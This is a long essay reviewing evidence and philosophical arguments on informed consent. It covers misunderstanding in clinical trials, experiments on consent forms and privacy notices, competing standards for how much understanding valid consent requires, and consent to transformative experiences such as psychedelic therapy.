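A more serious objection is that researchers have defined the misconception too loosely. A patient who expects to benefit may be hoping for the best, or may have the odds wrong, without being confused about what a trial is for. Horng and Grady proposed the term "therapeutic misestimation" for getting the odds wrong. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* takes up the term and gives the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a new drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. She may know what a trial is and still be making a terrible mistake. Tam and colleagues put the share of participants with a therapeutic misconception at 37.6 percent, but they counted people who did not realise the treatment might fail, which is closer to the violinist's error. The answers about random assignment are harder to attribute to optimism, because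 someone who thinks a doctor chose her drug when a computer did has a fact wrong.

According to Dunn and Palmer, Lidz and colleagues doubt that poor disclosure is the main reason the misconception persists. Their explanation is that researchers think of a trial as a way of testing a treatment, while most participants are thinking about their illness and interpret what they hear in terms of it. Researchers may encourage this without meaning to. Appelbaum points out that they avoid the word "experiment" and give trials names like MIRACL and BEST.

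### Which explanations work better

In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) collected 54 attempts to improve consent that had been tested in randomised trials. To combine studies that used different tests, they divided the gap between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. With an effect of 1, the average person given the improved explanation would outscore about 84 percent of those given the usual one, if scores follow a bell curve.

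| Change | Attempts that clearly raised understanding | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler or better-designed form | 9 of 22 | 1.73 |
| Longer discussion | 3 of 6 | 1.03 |
| Video or computer presentation | 5 of 16 | about 0.3, possibly chance |
| Quiz with feedback | 1 of 3 | not calculated |

(For longer discussions, the abstract gives 0.53 and the results section 1.03. The larger number is more likely to be right, since every subgroup the authors report came out above 0.53.)

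Most of the evidence that simpler forms help people understand comes from studies in which people only imagined that they might join a trial. In eight such studies the effect was 2.23. In the three studies with real trials it was 0.57, and the margin of error included zero. Coyne and colleagues tested patients considering real cancer trials, and those given an easy-to-read form scored 72 percent, against 69 percent for those given the standard form. The effect of a simpler form was also much smaller, 0.33, where a member of staff was present for both groups. That figure rests on only two studies, but it is plausible, because a bad form matters less when someone is there to explain it.

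Less evidence supports conversation, though some of it comes from real patients. Aaronson and colleagues had an oncology nurse telephone people considering cancer trials, in addition to the usual explanation. Those patients averaged 83 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who were not called. But not every conversation helps. In Vellore, India, Sarkar and colleagues replaced individual counselling with a group discussion for parents of malnourished children, and the parents scored 73 percent either way.

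Taub and colleagues ran the one successful quiz, which elderly volunteers could retake up to three times if they got anything wrong. The volunteers averaged 89 percent, against 69 percent in the comparison group. Some who retook the quiz may have just learned its answers, but a retake at least reveals misunderstandings while someone can still correct them.

Consent forms are hard to understand partly because they also serve lawyers. Benatar, Mortimer and colleagues (2012), in *A Booklet on Participants’ Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research*, examined 21 forms in use at an Auckland hospital and found that 44 percent of the words concerned participants' rights, and that these passages were harder to read than the description of the trial. The researchers moved them into a plainly written booklet. Inpatients who read the booklet with a shorter form got 62 percent of questions right,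 compared with 52 percent for those who read the standard form. Most of the gain was on questions about rights. Simplifying the description of the trial as well made no further difference to the score.

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of a consent form affects understanding. They rewrote a 21-page form from a real stroke-prevention trial as two simpler versions, of 14 and 3 pages, both below an American sixth-grade reading level (age eleven or twelve). Each of 334 American adults read one version online and then answered fourteen questions from memory. Average scores were 65.7 percent for the 21-page form, 79.3 percent for the 14-page form, and 69.3 percent for the 3-page form.

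The biggest difference was on a question about the drug's most common risk, which 31.1 percent of people answered correctly after reading the original form and 68.2 percent after reading the 14-page version. The participants were healthy, had no decision to make, and knew the researchers would test them, so real patients might well do worse. Nobody explained the forms to them, so the gain came from the form itself.

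Almost everyone in the experiment felt well informed, including 93 percent of those who read the 21-page form and then got a third of the questions wrong.

Recent trials again suggest that videos don't improve understanding. Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, ran their experiment inside a real study of obesity and heart disease. They sent 1,535 people either an 11-page text or the same text with a 13-minute video, presented by a doctor, by an actor playing a patient, or as a cartoon. Among those who agreed to join, 87.3 percent of the text-only group answered at least five of seven questions correctly. The video groups did no better, though scores that high left little room for improvement. In Zimbabwe, a 2025 trial with 921 young people, *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information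 video*, compared a video with paper information sheets, and both groups averaged 25.4 out of 30. A video can evidently replace the paper, which may be useful where many people read poorly.

A video's content may matter more than its format. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) made a video that explained randomisation, placebos, blinding and how research differs from care. They tested it on 154 people with conditions such as diabetes, cancer and depression, who imagined joining a trial. On a scale from 10 to 50, where a higher score means more misconception, those who saw the video averaged 26.4 and the others 30.9. Most of the misconception therefore remained. The two groups were about equally willing to take part, so researchers who fear that candour will deter volunteers may be worrying too much.

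A language barrier can also keep people from understanding terms. In a 2026 trial, *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, 91 people with limited English went through a simulated consent for cancer treatment. Perhaps the most important fact about the treatment was that it could not cure the disease. Of those given an English form, 34.8 percent understood this, compared with 60.0 percent of those given a bilingual form.

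### Shorter privacy notices

Nobody telephones website users to explain the terms, so a company that wants users to understand them has to rely on the notice. The usual proposal is to simplify it. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested two ways of doing so. One was to follow "best practice" advice on clear notices from lawmakers and interest groups. The other was to add a warning box that listed only the practices people would least expect. The box seemed promising because Ayres and Schwartz had found only a few Facebook terms that were worse than users expected.

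Ben-Shahar and his coauthor concluded that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016). Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless, and the two worried that readers would distrust a result that agreed with him. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they therefore sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting any data, which is a reasonable safeguard against bending the analysis to fit the conclusion. In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) went further and advised members to look for remedies other than disclosure.

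He may have overstated his claim. Plaut and Bartlett got the opposite result when they shortened the agreement on their simulated music site. The Behavioural Insights Team also cites earlier research in which better presentation improved comprehension. The results may differ depending on whether people read the simpler version, since a clearer notice doesn't help people who skip it.

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, thinks better drafting alone would not solve the problem, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that sets out every use of people's data, with all the conditions and exceptions, is too long for them to read or follow, but one short enough to read has to leave out the details, which are often what would have changed their minds.

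A weather app that sells location records could truthfully tell users, "We share your location with partners." That short notice leaves out who the partners are, how long they keep the records, and whether they can use them to work out where a user sleeps or which clinic she visits. A notice that covered all this might run to dozens of pages and would be out of date as soon as a partner resold the data. Nissenbaum concludes that clearer policies cannot fix notice-and-consent, because that approach assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they accept. She favors rules for each setting about what information sites may collect and whom they may give it to.

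The consent-form experiments suggest that the dilemma is less severe in medicine. People learned more from the 14-page form than from the longer or shorter one, so a middle length can work when researchers can list the important facts in advance. A company that sells data often cannot list them, because the consequences for a user depend on what other companies already hold about her and what they do next. A comprehension test would not show that these facts are missing, because someone could answer every question about the short weather notice correctly and still not know what the buyers can infer about her.

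### How much explanation can repair

The nurse's telephone call removed half of the wrong answers, since 17 percent of answers were wrong with it and 34 percent without it. The 14-page form removed about two-fifths, the Auckland booklet about a fifth, and the easy-to-read form in real cancer trials a tenth, though that last difference may have been chance. The questions and participants differed between studies, so the numbers are only a rough guide. But they suggest that hospitals and researchers could noticeably improve understanding at little cost, and that much misunderstanding would remain.

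The errors that remain are probably the more stubborn ones. Explaining randomisation again would not have helped the college graduate much, because she could already define it. She needed someone to ask how the researchers would choose her own drug, and to notice that her answer was wrong. That takes a conversation rather than a form, which may be part of why the nurse's call worked so well.

There is less reason for optimism about privacy notices. Simplifying them failed in one careful experiment and helped in another, and at most it could convey the facts a company is able to state. Whether people understand enough for their consent to be valid is a separate question, since a patient who cannot define a placebo may still know enough to decide.

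## How much a person must understand for consent to be valid

In a study published in 2019, Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts which facts people must understand before they can validly consent to biobank research, which uses stored tissue and health data. Once the panel had agreed on a list, Beskow and Weinfurt told the experts that a third of potential participants had not understood everything on it, even after reviewing the information again and retaking the test. By their own list, the experts should have turned those people away, but for several of the facts, more than 30 percent of the experts were unwilling to exclude someone who had not understood that fact.

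Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, agree with the experts' reluctance but think the list was wrong. They argue that if researchers believed poor understanding makes consent invalid, those researchers would have halted trials until they could test every participant. The reluctance proves little by itself, since people who work in research may dislike losing willing volunteers. But it suggests that many who say they hold a strict standard would not apply it.

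### Grasping the material facts

The strict standard comes mainly from Tom Beauchamp and his co-authors. In *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, Beauchamp (2017) says doctors must obtain informed consent because they must respect autonomy. He and James Childress explain autonomy elsewhere as acting freely on a plan one has chosen for oneself. A patient who thinks an operation will cure her, when it can only ease her pain, has chosen a plan the surgeon is not carrying out.

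A person can give valid consent without understanding everything. Beauchamp and Faden require her to understand only the material risks, the ones a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. In their fuller 1986 account, what she must understand also depends on what she herself would consider relevant. A small risk to the nerves in the fingertips might be immaterial to most people but decisive for a violinist. A rough idea of how likely and how bad the main harms are would normally be enough.

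On this view, what the patient must understand determines what a doctor must disclose. The major codes of research ethics reflect the same view. Gutmann Koch (2024) proposes that American law adopt it by requiring doctors to ensure that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

### Much disclosure, little understanding

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich have argued since *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (2015) that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements with separate purposes. Their main argument compares two trials of a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first trial, the researcher knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both and warns him that there may be others. In the second, the researcher also knows about C but tells her volunteer only what the first volunteer was told. Both volunteers understand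 what they are told and agree to take part.

The first consent seems valid, since every new drug has unknown risks, but the second does not seem valid. The two volunteers understand the same facts, so the difference must lie in what the researchers did. Millum and Bromwich say that the second researcher controlled the volunteer's decision by choosing what he got to consider. To avoid this, a researcher must disclose any fact she knows if she has reason to think it relevant to the person's decision and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. She must do so even if she wants to spare him worry. She must also explain the facts in a way he can follow, so explaining the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish would not be enough.

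The volunteer himself needs to understand much less. He must know that the researcher is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. Otherwise, his "yes" might answer some other question. If a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood and he says "yes" because he thinks she asked about the traffic, he has not permitted the blood test. But a patient who understands the request can permit the test without knowing its risks or purpose, just as people lend a car for an hour without asking why.

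*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) uses the example of a muscle biopsy to work out how exactly a person must understand what he is permitting. A doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm. She means a wide "gun needle", but he hasn't looked at the equipment and is picturing the thin kind used for blood tests. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the wide one, even if it surprises him. If he took it to mean only the thin kind, he has consented to neither, because consent covers only what both of them understood by the request.

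However, the comparison of the two trials doesn't settle whether consent is valid when someone is told about a risk but fails to take it in, because both volunteers understood everything the researchers told them. Millum and Bromwich give another example, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer. His oncologist carefully explains an early trial of an experimental vaccine. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether he is worried about the risks. He is surprised to hear there are any, because she is a doctor and he assumed it was safe. On Millum and Bromwich's account, Miguel's consent was valid, but readers who start from Beauchamp's standard will probably disagree.

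### Fair dealing and honest communication

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer describe a man who asks a neighbour to lend him her lawn blower. She mishears it as "lawn mower" and says yes, though she would have refused to lend the blower. They think he does nothing wrong by taking it, and that this matters more than whether she really consented. Millum and Bromwich agree that he may take it, but reply that the validity of her consent still matters. If he had asked to keep the blower, they say, she would have good reason to ask for it back once the mistake was discovered.

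Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), apply the same idea to research. They argue that Beauchamp's standard is unfair to researchers, who would have no clear notice of when consent is valid and would bear too much responsibility for what other people understand. Under their model, researchers may rely on a person's consent if they have treated that person fairly and reasonably believe that the person agreed.

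Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives another reason to care about what the other party can observe. People use consent to make close dealings with one another safe as well as permissible. If the validity of consent depended on a hidden state of mind, even a conscientious surgeon would risk wronging a patient whenever she relied on a "yes". Bolinger sympathises with the fair-transaction model but notes that Miller and Wertheimer only outline it, leaving much unsaid about what fair treatment is.

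In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill describe consent as setting aside, for a particular purpose, a norm that protects a person's body, liberty or privacy. A patient who agrees to surgery, for example, sets aside the norm against cutting her body. Consent, they write, is not primarily "a way of exercising individual autonomy" (quoted in Millum and Bromwich). On this account, the person asking for consent must say honestly what she wants permission to do, but need not supply every fact that might bear on the decision.

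Commentators disagree about how much Manson and O'Neill's argument requires patients to understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it implies that patients need not hear about or understand the risks, so long as they can easily look up the facts if they suspect abuse. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty instead reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring communication to succeed, so that the patient understands the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives that the doctor must disclose. If he is right, their standard is about as hard to meet as Beauchamp's.

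### One patient and one app user

Suppose a man with depression joins a trial that compares two standard drugs. A researcher tells him plainly that a computer will assign the drug at random. Like nearly half of trial participants, he does not understand this, and he believes that the doctor will pick the drug that suits him. In a variant, one group gets a placebo.

Suppose a woman installs a weather app, knowing that it uses her location for the forecast. She taps "I agree" without opening the terms, which also let the company sell her location records. In a variant, the company puts "We sell your location to advertisers" right beside the button, and she taps the button without looking at the notice.

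Applied to these cases, the four standards give roughly these verdicts:

| Standard | Trial of two standard drugs | Trial with a placebo | Sale of data buried in the terms | Sale stated beside the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material facts | probably invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| Much disclosure, little understanding | valid | doubtful | invalid for the sale | invalid for the sale |
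| Fair transaction | valid | invalid | invalid for the sale | probably valid |
| Honest communication | valid, unless the patient must understand | valid, unless the patient must understand | invalid for the sale | valid, unless the user must understand |

Beauchamp could perhaps accept the first patient's consent, on the ground that a reasonable person wouldn't care how a computer or a doctor chose between two equally good drugs. But some patients do care, such as the college graduate in Appelbaum's study, who hoped that her drug would not be chosen by chance. On Faden and Beauchamp's fuller account, that hope makes random assignment material for her.

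The two depression trials are Miller and Wertheimer's examples, and a post on the blog of PRIM&R, an American research-ethics organisation, describes them in detail. In the first, the patient can expect about the same result as in ordinary care, and Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to dismiss his choice after researchers have properly informed him. Kaye (2020), in *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*, likewise holds that consent can be valid even if the person does not understand randomisation.

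When a trial uses a placebo, Miller and Wertheimer reach the opposite conclusion, because the patient doesn't know he may go without treatment. So in their view, how much a patient must understand depends on what he stands to lose. The PRIM&R post argues that people should always know they are research subjects, however small the risk. That is a good reason to keep explaining, but it doesn't show that consent is void when someone misunderstands a harmless study.

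Millum and Bromwich's view of the placebo trial is harder to predict. Following the reasoning about Vincent's needle, a man who thought "medication" meant an antidepressant has not agreed to take a sugar pill. But one could also say that he agreed to swallow whatever pill the researchers gave him.

The app user's case is clearer, at least when the sale is buried in the terms. Millum and Bromwich require very little understanding, and say that the same requirement applies to contracts as to medicine. Courts apply a different test and look for outward assent. The app user does not know that she is permitting a sale, so she fails even Millum and Bromwich's requirement, and her consent covers only the forecast.

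The company has probably failed at disclosure too. It knows about the sale and has reason to think that users would care. Millum and Bromwich warn that researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep explaining things in ways they know don't work when better ways are available. They also compare long consent forms to the terms and conditions that people accept after barely looking at them. A company that puts an important fact where it knows hardly anyone will look is open to the same complaint.

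The company might reply that she agreed to whatever the terms contained. Dougherty discusses a similar case, in which Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something as a surprise, without saying what it is, and Cameron says yes. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can fairly say that he never agreed to it, because he agreed only to the sorts of thing he would have had in mind as a surprise. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts unread terms might consent to ordinary rules about refunds or software updates, but not to a clause that lets strangers work out where she sleeps.

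On this view, a cynic who assumes that every app sells all its users' data may have consented to the sale, while a trusting user who tapped the same button did not. The company cannot tell which of them consented, and this kind of uncertainty worries Bolinger.

When the sale is stated beside the button, the company has a much better case. Dougherty holds that people who choose not to learn facts the other party has properly disclosed cannot use their ignorance to challenge their consent. He gives terms and conditions of reasonable length as an example. On Millum and Bromwich's account, she still has not consented to the sale, though someone who relies on a "yes" with no reason to suspect a misunderstanding may be blameless. A doctor with one patient could be in that position, but a company has a harder time claiming this if its logs show that most users tap the button within a second.

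### Objections to a low standard

If most trial participants gave valid consent despite their mistakes, those mistakes are not a scandal for medicine. But a standard that lenient risks making almost any agreement valid. Millum and Bromwich test their own view on Billy, who has epilepsy that drugs do not control and is joining an early trial of a device that surgeons implant in the brain. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains it, barely skims the form and asks no questions. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something in, but probably not what could go wrong.

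Millum and Bromwich accept that it would be wrong to enrol Billy. One possible reason is that the doctor explained the study badly, by using jargon or a form that was too hard for him. But even if she explained everything well, they say, researchers have a separate duty to help people make good decisions, and the duty grows with the stakes. Researchers should therefore test Billy's understanding, though they might not need to test someone who is only giving a sample to a biobank.

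This gets the practical answer right, but it implies that if the doctor explained everything well and the surgeons operated anyway, the surgeons would have failed in their duty of care without violating Billy's right to decide who opens his skull. Many people would say they had violated that right.

Dougherty's own objection uses a case in which nobody is careless. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull him out at once, with a 50 percent risk of paralysing him. She can also wait for engineers who could free him safely, but there is a 10 percent chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill him. Her third option is to prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush his foot. The medic and the refugee share no language, so she gestures that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

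The refugee knows that he is consenting, how to do so, and that the medic will move him. The medic has hidden nothing, because she had no means of telling him more. So by Millum and Bromwich's test his consent looks valid. Dougherty thinks it is not, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or that there are other options. In his view the medic must do whatever is best for the refugee, as she would if he were unconscious.

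The case is persuasive because it reverses the comparison between the two drug trials. The volunteers in the trials understood the same facts, so the fault had to lie in the disclosure. The medic does nothing wrong, so any defect in the refugee's consent must come from what the refugee does not know. Together the cases suggest that inadequate disclosure and inadequate understanding can each invalidate consent on their own.

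Dougherty concludes that the person asking for consent must disclose what she can reasonably be expected to disclose, and the person consenting must understand the major risks and benefits and the alternatives. He does not have to understand everything he is told. A patient can usually give valid consent without knowing the details of minor side effects or who is funding a study, even if the researcher had a duty to tell him.

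Dougherty also thinks people can accept some risks that they have tried and failed to understand. A patient who cannot grasp what a particular side effect is may still know that it is likely but minor, and can decide to put up with it. The refugee cannot do this, because he doesn't know that there is a serious risk. So for Dougherty, whether poor understanding invalidates consent depends on which facts people missed. Dougherty rejects both the view that it makes most medical consent invalid and the view that it never matters.

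In a 2003 article in *The Lancet*, Gopal Sreenivasan defends a low standard on different grounds. He thinks researchers must take reasonable steps to explain a study but need not ensure that people comprehend it. Participants need only understand what consenting means and have a basic description of what will happen to them, such as injections. He argues that when independent reviewers have found that a trial's expected benefits to participants outweigh its risks, an ignorant decision to join should be respected, just as an ignorant decision to stay out already is.

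This works well for trials that an ethics committee has judged favourable to participants. It works much less well for research that mainly benefits future patients. It doesn't apply to the weather app, because no independent reviewer has checked that selling location records is favourable to users.

### Objections to a high standard

The strongest argument for Beauchamp's standard is that people want to choose the option that suits them, and they cannot do that if they have the important facts wrong. But if researchers applied the standard strictly, they would have to turn away many people who want to take part. People with less schooling are more likely to misunderstand randomisation and placebos, so they would be turned away most often, sometimes from trials that offered them a good chance of better treatment.

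The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that doctors must normally respect a capable patient's refusal of a safe and useful operation, even when he refuses because he has misunderstood the facts. So if a confused "yes" never counted, a confused patient in ordinary care could, strangely, refuse an operation but not accept one. This asymmetry makes some sense, since a refusal only keeps other people away from his body. But it would leave people who struggle with medical information untreated unless doctors had some other justification for treating them.

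*Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, a 2018 review of the ethics literature on trials run in everyday practice, found that most authors accept simplified consent, or none at all, when taking part adds little risk.

Defenders of a high standard have some good replies. They ask for substantial understanding and not perfection, and many people who fail a first test would pass after another conversation, as the nurse's telephone calls to cancer patients suggest. Doctors also have a duty to explain again when they notice that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk, even if the first explanation was excellent. If the only purpose of disclosure were to prevent deceit, it would be hard to see why. (Millum and Bromwich can answer that the duty of care explains it.)

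Some defenders go further and say that a real opportunity to understand is enough to respect a person's autonomy. This would make consent valid for the patient who ignored a good explanation, but it removes most of the difference between their view and Miller and Wertheimer's. Others suggest that a patient can validly consent if he knows that he understands poorly and still prefers to go ahead. Miguel would not meet this condition, because he thought he understood well.

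Dougherty's position seems the most defensible of these. It explains why misunderstanding how a computer picks between two equivalent drugs is tolerable but not knowing that paralysis is likely is not, and it doesn't require every patient to pass a test. But it leaves a lot to judgement, because someone has to decide which risks are major.

### What the low standards still rule out

The philosophers who require little understanding for valid consent offer less support for notice-and-consent than its defenders might hope. Millum and Bromwich, like Sreenivasan, hold that people must at least know what they are permitting. Manson and O'Neill require honest communication about it. Miller and Wertheimer come closest to dropping the requirement that people know what they are permitting. They accept the consent of a neighbour who didn't know which tool she was lending, but the borrower had asked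 her openly and hadn't misled her. None of these philosophers would let a company rely on agreement to a practice it had concealed.

Accounts differ on what counts as concealment. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a person can control someone's decision by concealment only if she knows what she is leaving out. A researcher who has neglected to read about a well-known danger fails in her professional duties, but the volunteer's consent may still be valid. Dougherty includes anything the person asking for consent can reasonably be expected to know. He says that a researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 could not have warned him about radioactivity, but one who did so in 2000 without a warning would not have valid consent.

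How much the weather app's company must tell users depends on which test is right. Suppose the company sells location records to a broker and deliberately never asks what the broker does with them. Under Millum and Bromwich's test, it could tell users about the sale but not the consequences, because it would not be withholding anything it knew. Under Dougherty's test, it would also have to tell them what it could have learned by asking.

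## Agreeing to outcomes that cannot be known in advance

Even if the weather app's company had asked the broker every question it could think of, it might not have learned what would happen to its users. The broker may not know yet who will buy the location records, and nobody knows what software will be able to work out from them in ten years, so even full disclosure could not cover everything that might be done with the records.

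People can be ignorant of what they are agreeing to in at least four ways, which call for different remedies:

| Kind of ignorance | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The person did not look | An app user taps "I agree" without opening the terms | A notice she will see, and a reason to read it |
| The person could not follow | A patient reads the form and does not grasp what a placebo is | A plainer form or a longer conversation |
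| The person knows the possible outcomes but not which will occur | A surgeon says that one patient in a hundred has a stroke | Honest probabilities |
| The person cannot list or imagine the outcomes | A patient is about to take a powerful hallucinogen for the first time | Nothing a notice could add |

Most of the failures of consent in studies of websites and clinical trials happen because people don't read the terms or don't understand them. Writers on consent seldom see ordinary risk as a problem. For example, a surgeon can tell her patient what he needs to know about the risk of a stroke, even though neither of them knows whether he will have one.

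Philosophers call ignorance of an outcome irreducible if only experiencing the outcome could remove it. This condition is strict, because even if nobody knows a new drug's side effects today, later patients can learn about them from the people who took it first. Those first patients have no earlier patients to learn from, and they may not be able to back out. *More than one and less than many*, an article on early trials of gene and cell therapies in children, reports that ethicists want researchers to follow consent procedures more strictly where uncertainty is greater, and that treatments that may be irreversible make continuing consent harder.

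### The case that ignorance defeats consent

In 1989 Susan Dodds and Karen Jones argued that a woman cannot give fully informed consent to a surrogacy contract. She may believe she will feel nothing for the child, and may try to make sure of it, but she cannot guarantee it. If she does become attached, her feelings ought to count in her decision to give up the child, but by then she has already made it. Terese McFadden, a former surrogate, wrote in 1988 that near the end of her pregnancy she realised she wanted to keep the baby.

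A surrogate's doctor may do nothing wrong and tell her everything known about pregnancy, including that she cannot predict how she will feel. If her consent is still defective, the defect must lie in her understanding, as it did with Dougherty's refugee. An interpreter would have solved the refugee's problem, but nobody can explain to the surrogate how an experience she has not had will feel.

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave this kind of argument a general form in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way. One of Paul's examples, repeated in Jennett's *Transformative Experiences*, is the durian, a pungent tropical fruit whose taste nobody can know from a description. Some experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Jacobs retells her two best-known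 cases, becoming a vampire and becoming a parent, in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023).

On the usual theory of rational choice, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be for her, weights that value by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people make these estimates by imagining what it would be like to live through the outcome. They can't do this before they taste durian or have a child for the first time, though the problem is serious only for the choice about having a child.

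The change in values is a separate difficulty that even a perfect forecast would not remove. Suppose a woman who loves her work and free evenings rates life without children at 8 and life with a child at 3, but would rate them at 2 and 9 after having a child. Even if she knew all four numbers in advance, she would still have to decide which pair to use.

Someone deciding whether to have a child could rely on surveys of parents. Paul objects that a person who does not want children, but has them because parents report more satisfaction, has handed a central decision of her life to experts. Low rates of regret are little help either. Jacobs points out that even if no vampire regretted becoming one, that would not tell anyone whether to become a vampire, because the vampires surveyed have vampire values.

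### Jacobs on psychedelic therapy

Jacobs applies Paul's argument to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy, in which a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin or LSD with a therapist's support. People often say the experience is impossible to put into words, and some come out of it with different priorities. Jacobs cites a study by Noorani and colleagues of smokers who smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried and failed to quit an average of seven times. Those who quit after the treatment often described quitting as one of its least important effects.

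In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18 percent of participants reported that their values had changed for the better and 5 percent for the worse, so most reported neither. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25 and 7 percent. But Jacobs's argument requires only a serious chance of such a change, and these figures are high enough for that.

Jacobs separates two purposes of informed consent in medicine. It stops doctors from treating people without permission, and it helps patients choose what suits their own values. Jacobs thinks patients can give permission for psychedelic treatment. He compares them to a gambler who pays $20 to roll a die for a surprise, without knowing how many sides the die has or what the surprise is. The bet may be foolish, but the gambler has made his own choice. Medicine requires more understanding than that, which Jacobs believes a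 patient can gain by discussing the treatment at length and talking to former patients.

She still cannot weigh the treatment against her values, because she doesn't know what it will be like or which values she will have afterward. Jacobs concludes that her consent can be valid but not informed.

Jacobs argues that it is not enough to tell the patient that part of the treatment is beyond imagining, because doctors would not accept a patient's ignorance of the material facts about any other treatment. Marriage is different, even though people marry without knowing who they will become, because a spouse is not a professional with a duty of care towards a vulnerable patient.

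He does not want doctors to refuse the treatment for this reason, since they cannot have a duty to obtain informed consent when it is unobtainable. He wants them to tell patients frankly that they are taking a leap, and perhaps to call the decision a "choice" or a "commitment" instead. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, a 2025 literature review, also lists unpredictable effects, including lasting changes in belief and personality, among the things that make disclosure difficult.

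### Villiger's reply

Daniel Villiger, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, thinks patients can give informed consent to such treatments. In *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, a commentary on his work, Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) describe him as arguing that irreducible ignorance does not necessarily invalidate a decision.

He first argues that people may be able to imagine part of a transformative experience, because it has something in common with experiences they have already had. His most striking evidence concerns people with body integrity identity disorder, who feel that a limb does not belong to their body and may want a surgeon to remove it. Many of them rehearse by tying up the leg and using crutches, and so learn how they would get around and how strangers would react. A study of 21 people who had an amputation found that they were very happy with their bodies and that none regretted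 it. People who go to such lengths to get an operation are an unusual group, but at least some of them seem to have known what they were choosing.

Rehearsal doesn't work for everything. Villiger (2024) concedes in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* that, until it happens, nobody can form any idea of losing the sense of a separate self, as some people do on psychedelics.

Whether people later regret a choice is weak evidence of whether they could imagine its outcome when they agreed to it. Most surrogates do not regret their choice, and some researchers have inferred from this that they understood what they were agreeing to. Villiger rejects the inference, although it would support his argument. The pregnancy may have changed a woman's values so that she now welcomes an outcome she would have refused if she had foreseen it. A high rate of regret doesn't prove a lack of understanding either.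 About 20 percent of women who are sterilised at 30 or younger later regret it, but some of them may have understood that they might change their minds.

A better test would be whether people can predict their own feelings. Mathony and Messerli compared people's predictions about transformative and ordinary experiences and found them about equally poor. This suggests that transformative treatments may not be a special problem, but it also raises doubts about consent in general. Villiger himself is cautious about this evidence, partly because Paul is concerned with more than feelings. Someone could predict exactly how happy she will be and still not know what she will care about.

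His main argument therefore starts from why patients need to understand anything, which is that informed consent developed to protect them from doctors who knew more than they did and decided for them. To correct this, doctors must help patients understand the general risks and benefits, along with anything that matters to them in particular. Doctors must also say what is not known. Patients who are told that a treatment may change them in ways neither they nor their doctor can foresee are aware of that risk and can decide whether to take it. Forbidding them to take it would remove that decision from them in the name of their autonomy.

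Villiger adds that a doctor cannot have a duty to supply information that does not exist. This is true, but it shows only that the doctor is blameless, as Dougherty's medic was. It matters more that Villiger's patient, unlike the refugee, knows there is a risk he cannot picture.

Taylor (2024) argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that a person needs to know more to consent than to be autonomous, so ignorance can undermine her consent while leaving her autonomy intact. If he is right, Villiger could show that a person chooses autonomously when she cannot know the outcome in advance, but this would not show that she has consented to that outcome.

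Jacobs and Villiger differ little in practice. Both would let a severely depressed patient take psilocybin after a frank conversation about what cannot be known in advance, and they disagree mainly about whether to call her consent informed. But on either view, a warning such as "This may change you in ways we cannot foresee" is of little use alone. It is equally true of a mild change and a catastrophic one, and a patient deciding whether to go ahead needs some idea of which she is risking.

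### What a limit on losses can do

Suppose a person can leave things as they are, which she values at 0, or accept an offer. The offer has a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 to her and a 10 percent chance of an outcome she cannot imagine, whose value is x. Its expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × x = 9 + 0.1x.

Accepting is better than refusing only if x is above −90. She has no idea whether it is, so she cannot use the calculation to decide.

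If someone can guarantee that x will be no worse than −50, the offer is worth at least 9 − 5 = 4. This limit partly substitutes for understanding the unknown outcome, so she can sensibly accept the offer without finding out anything more about what that outcome would be like.

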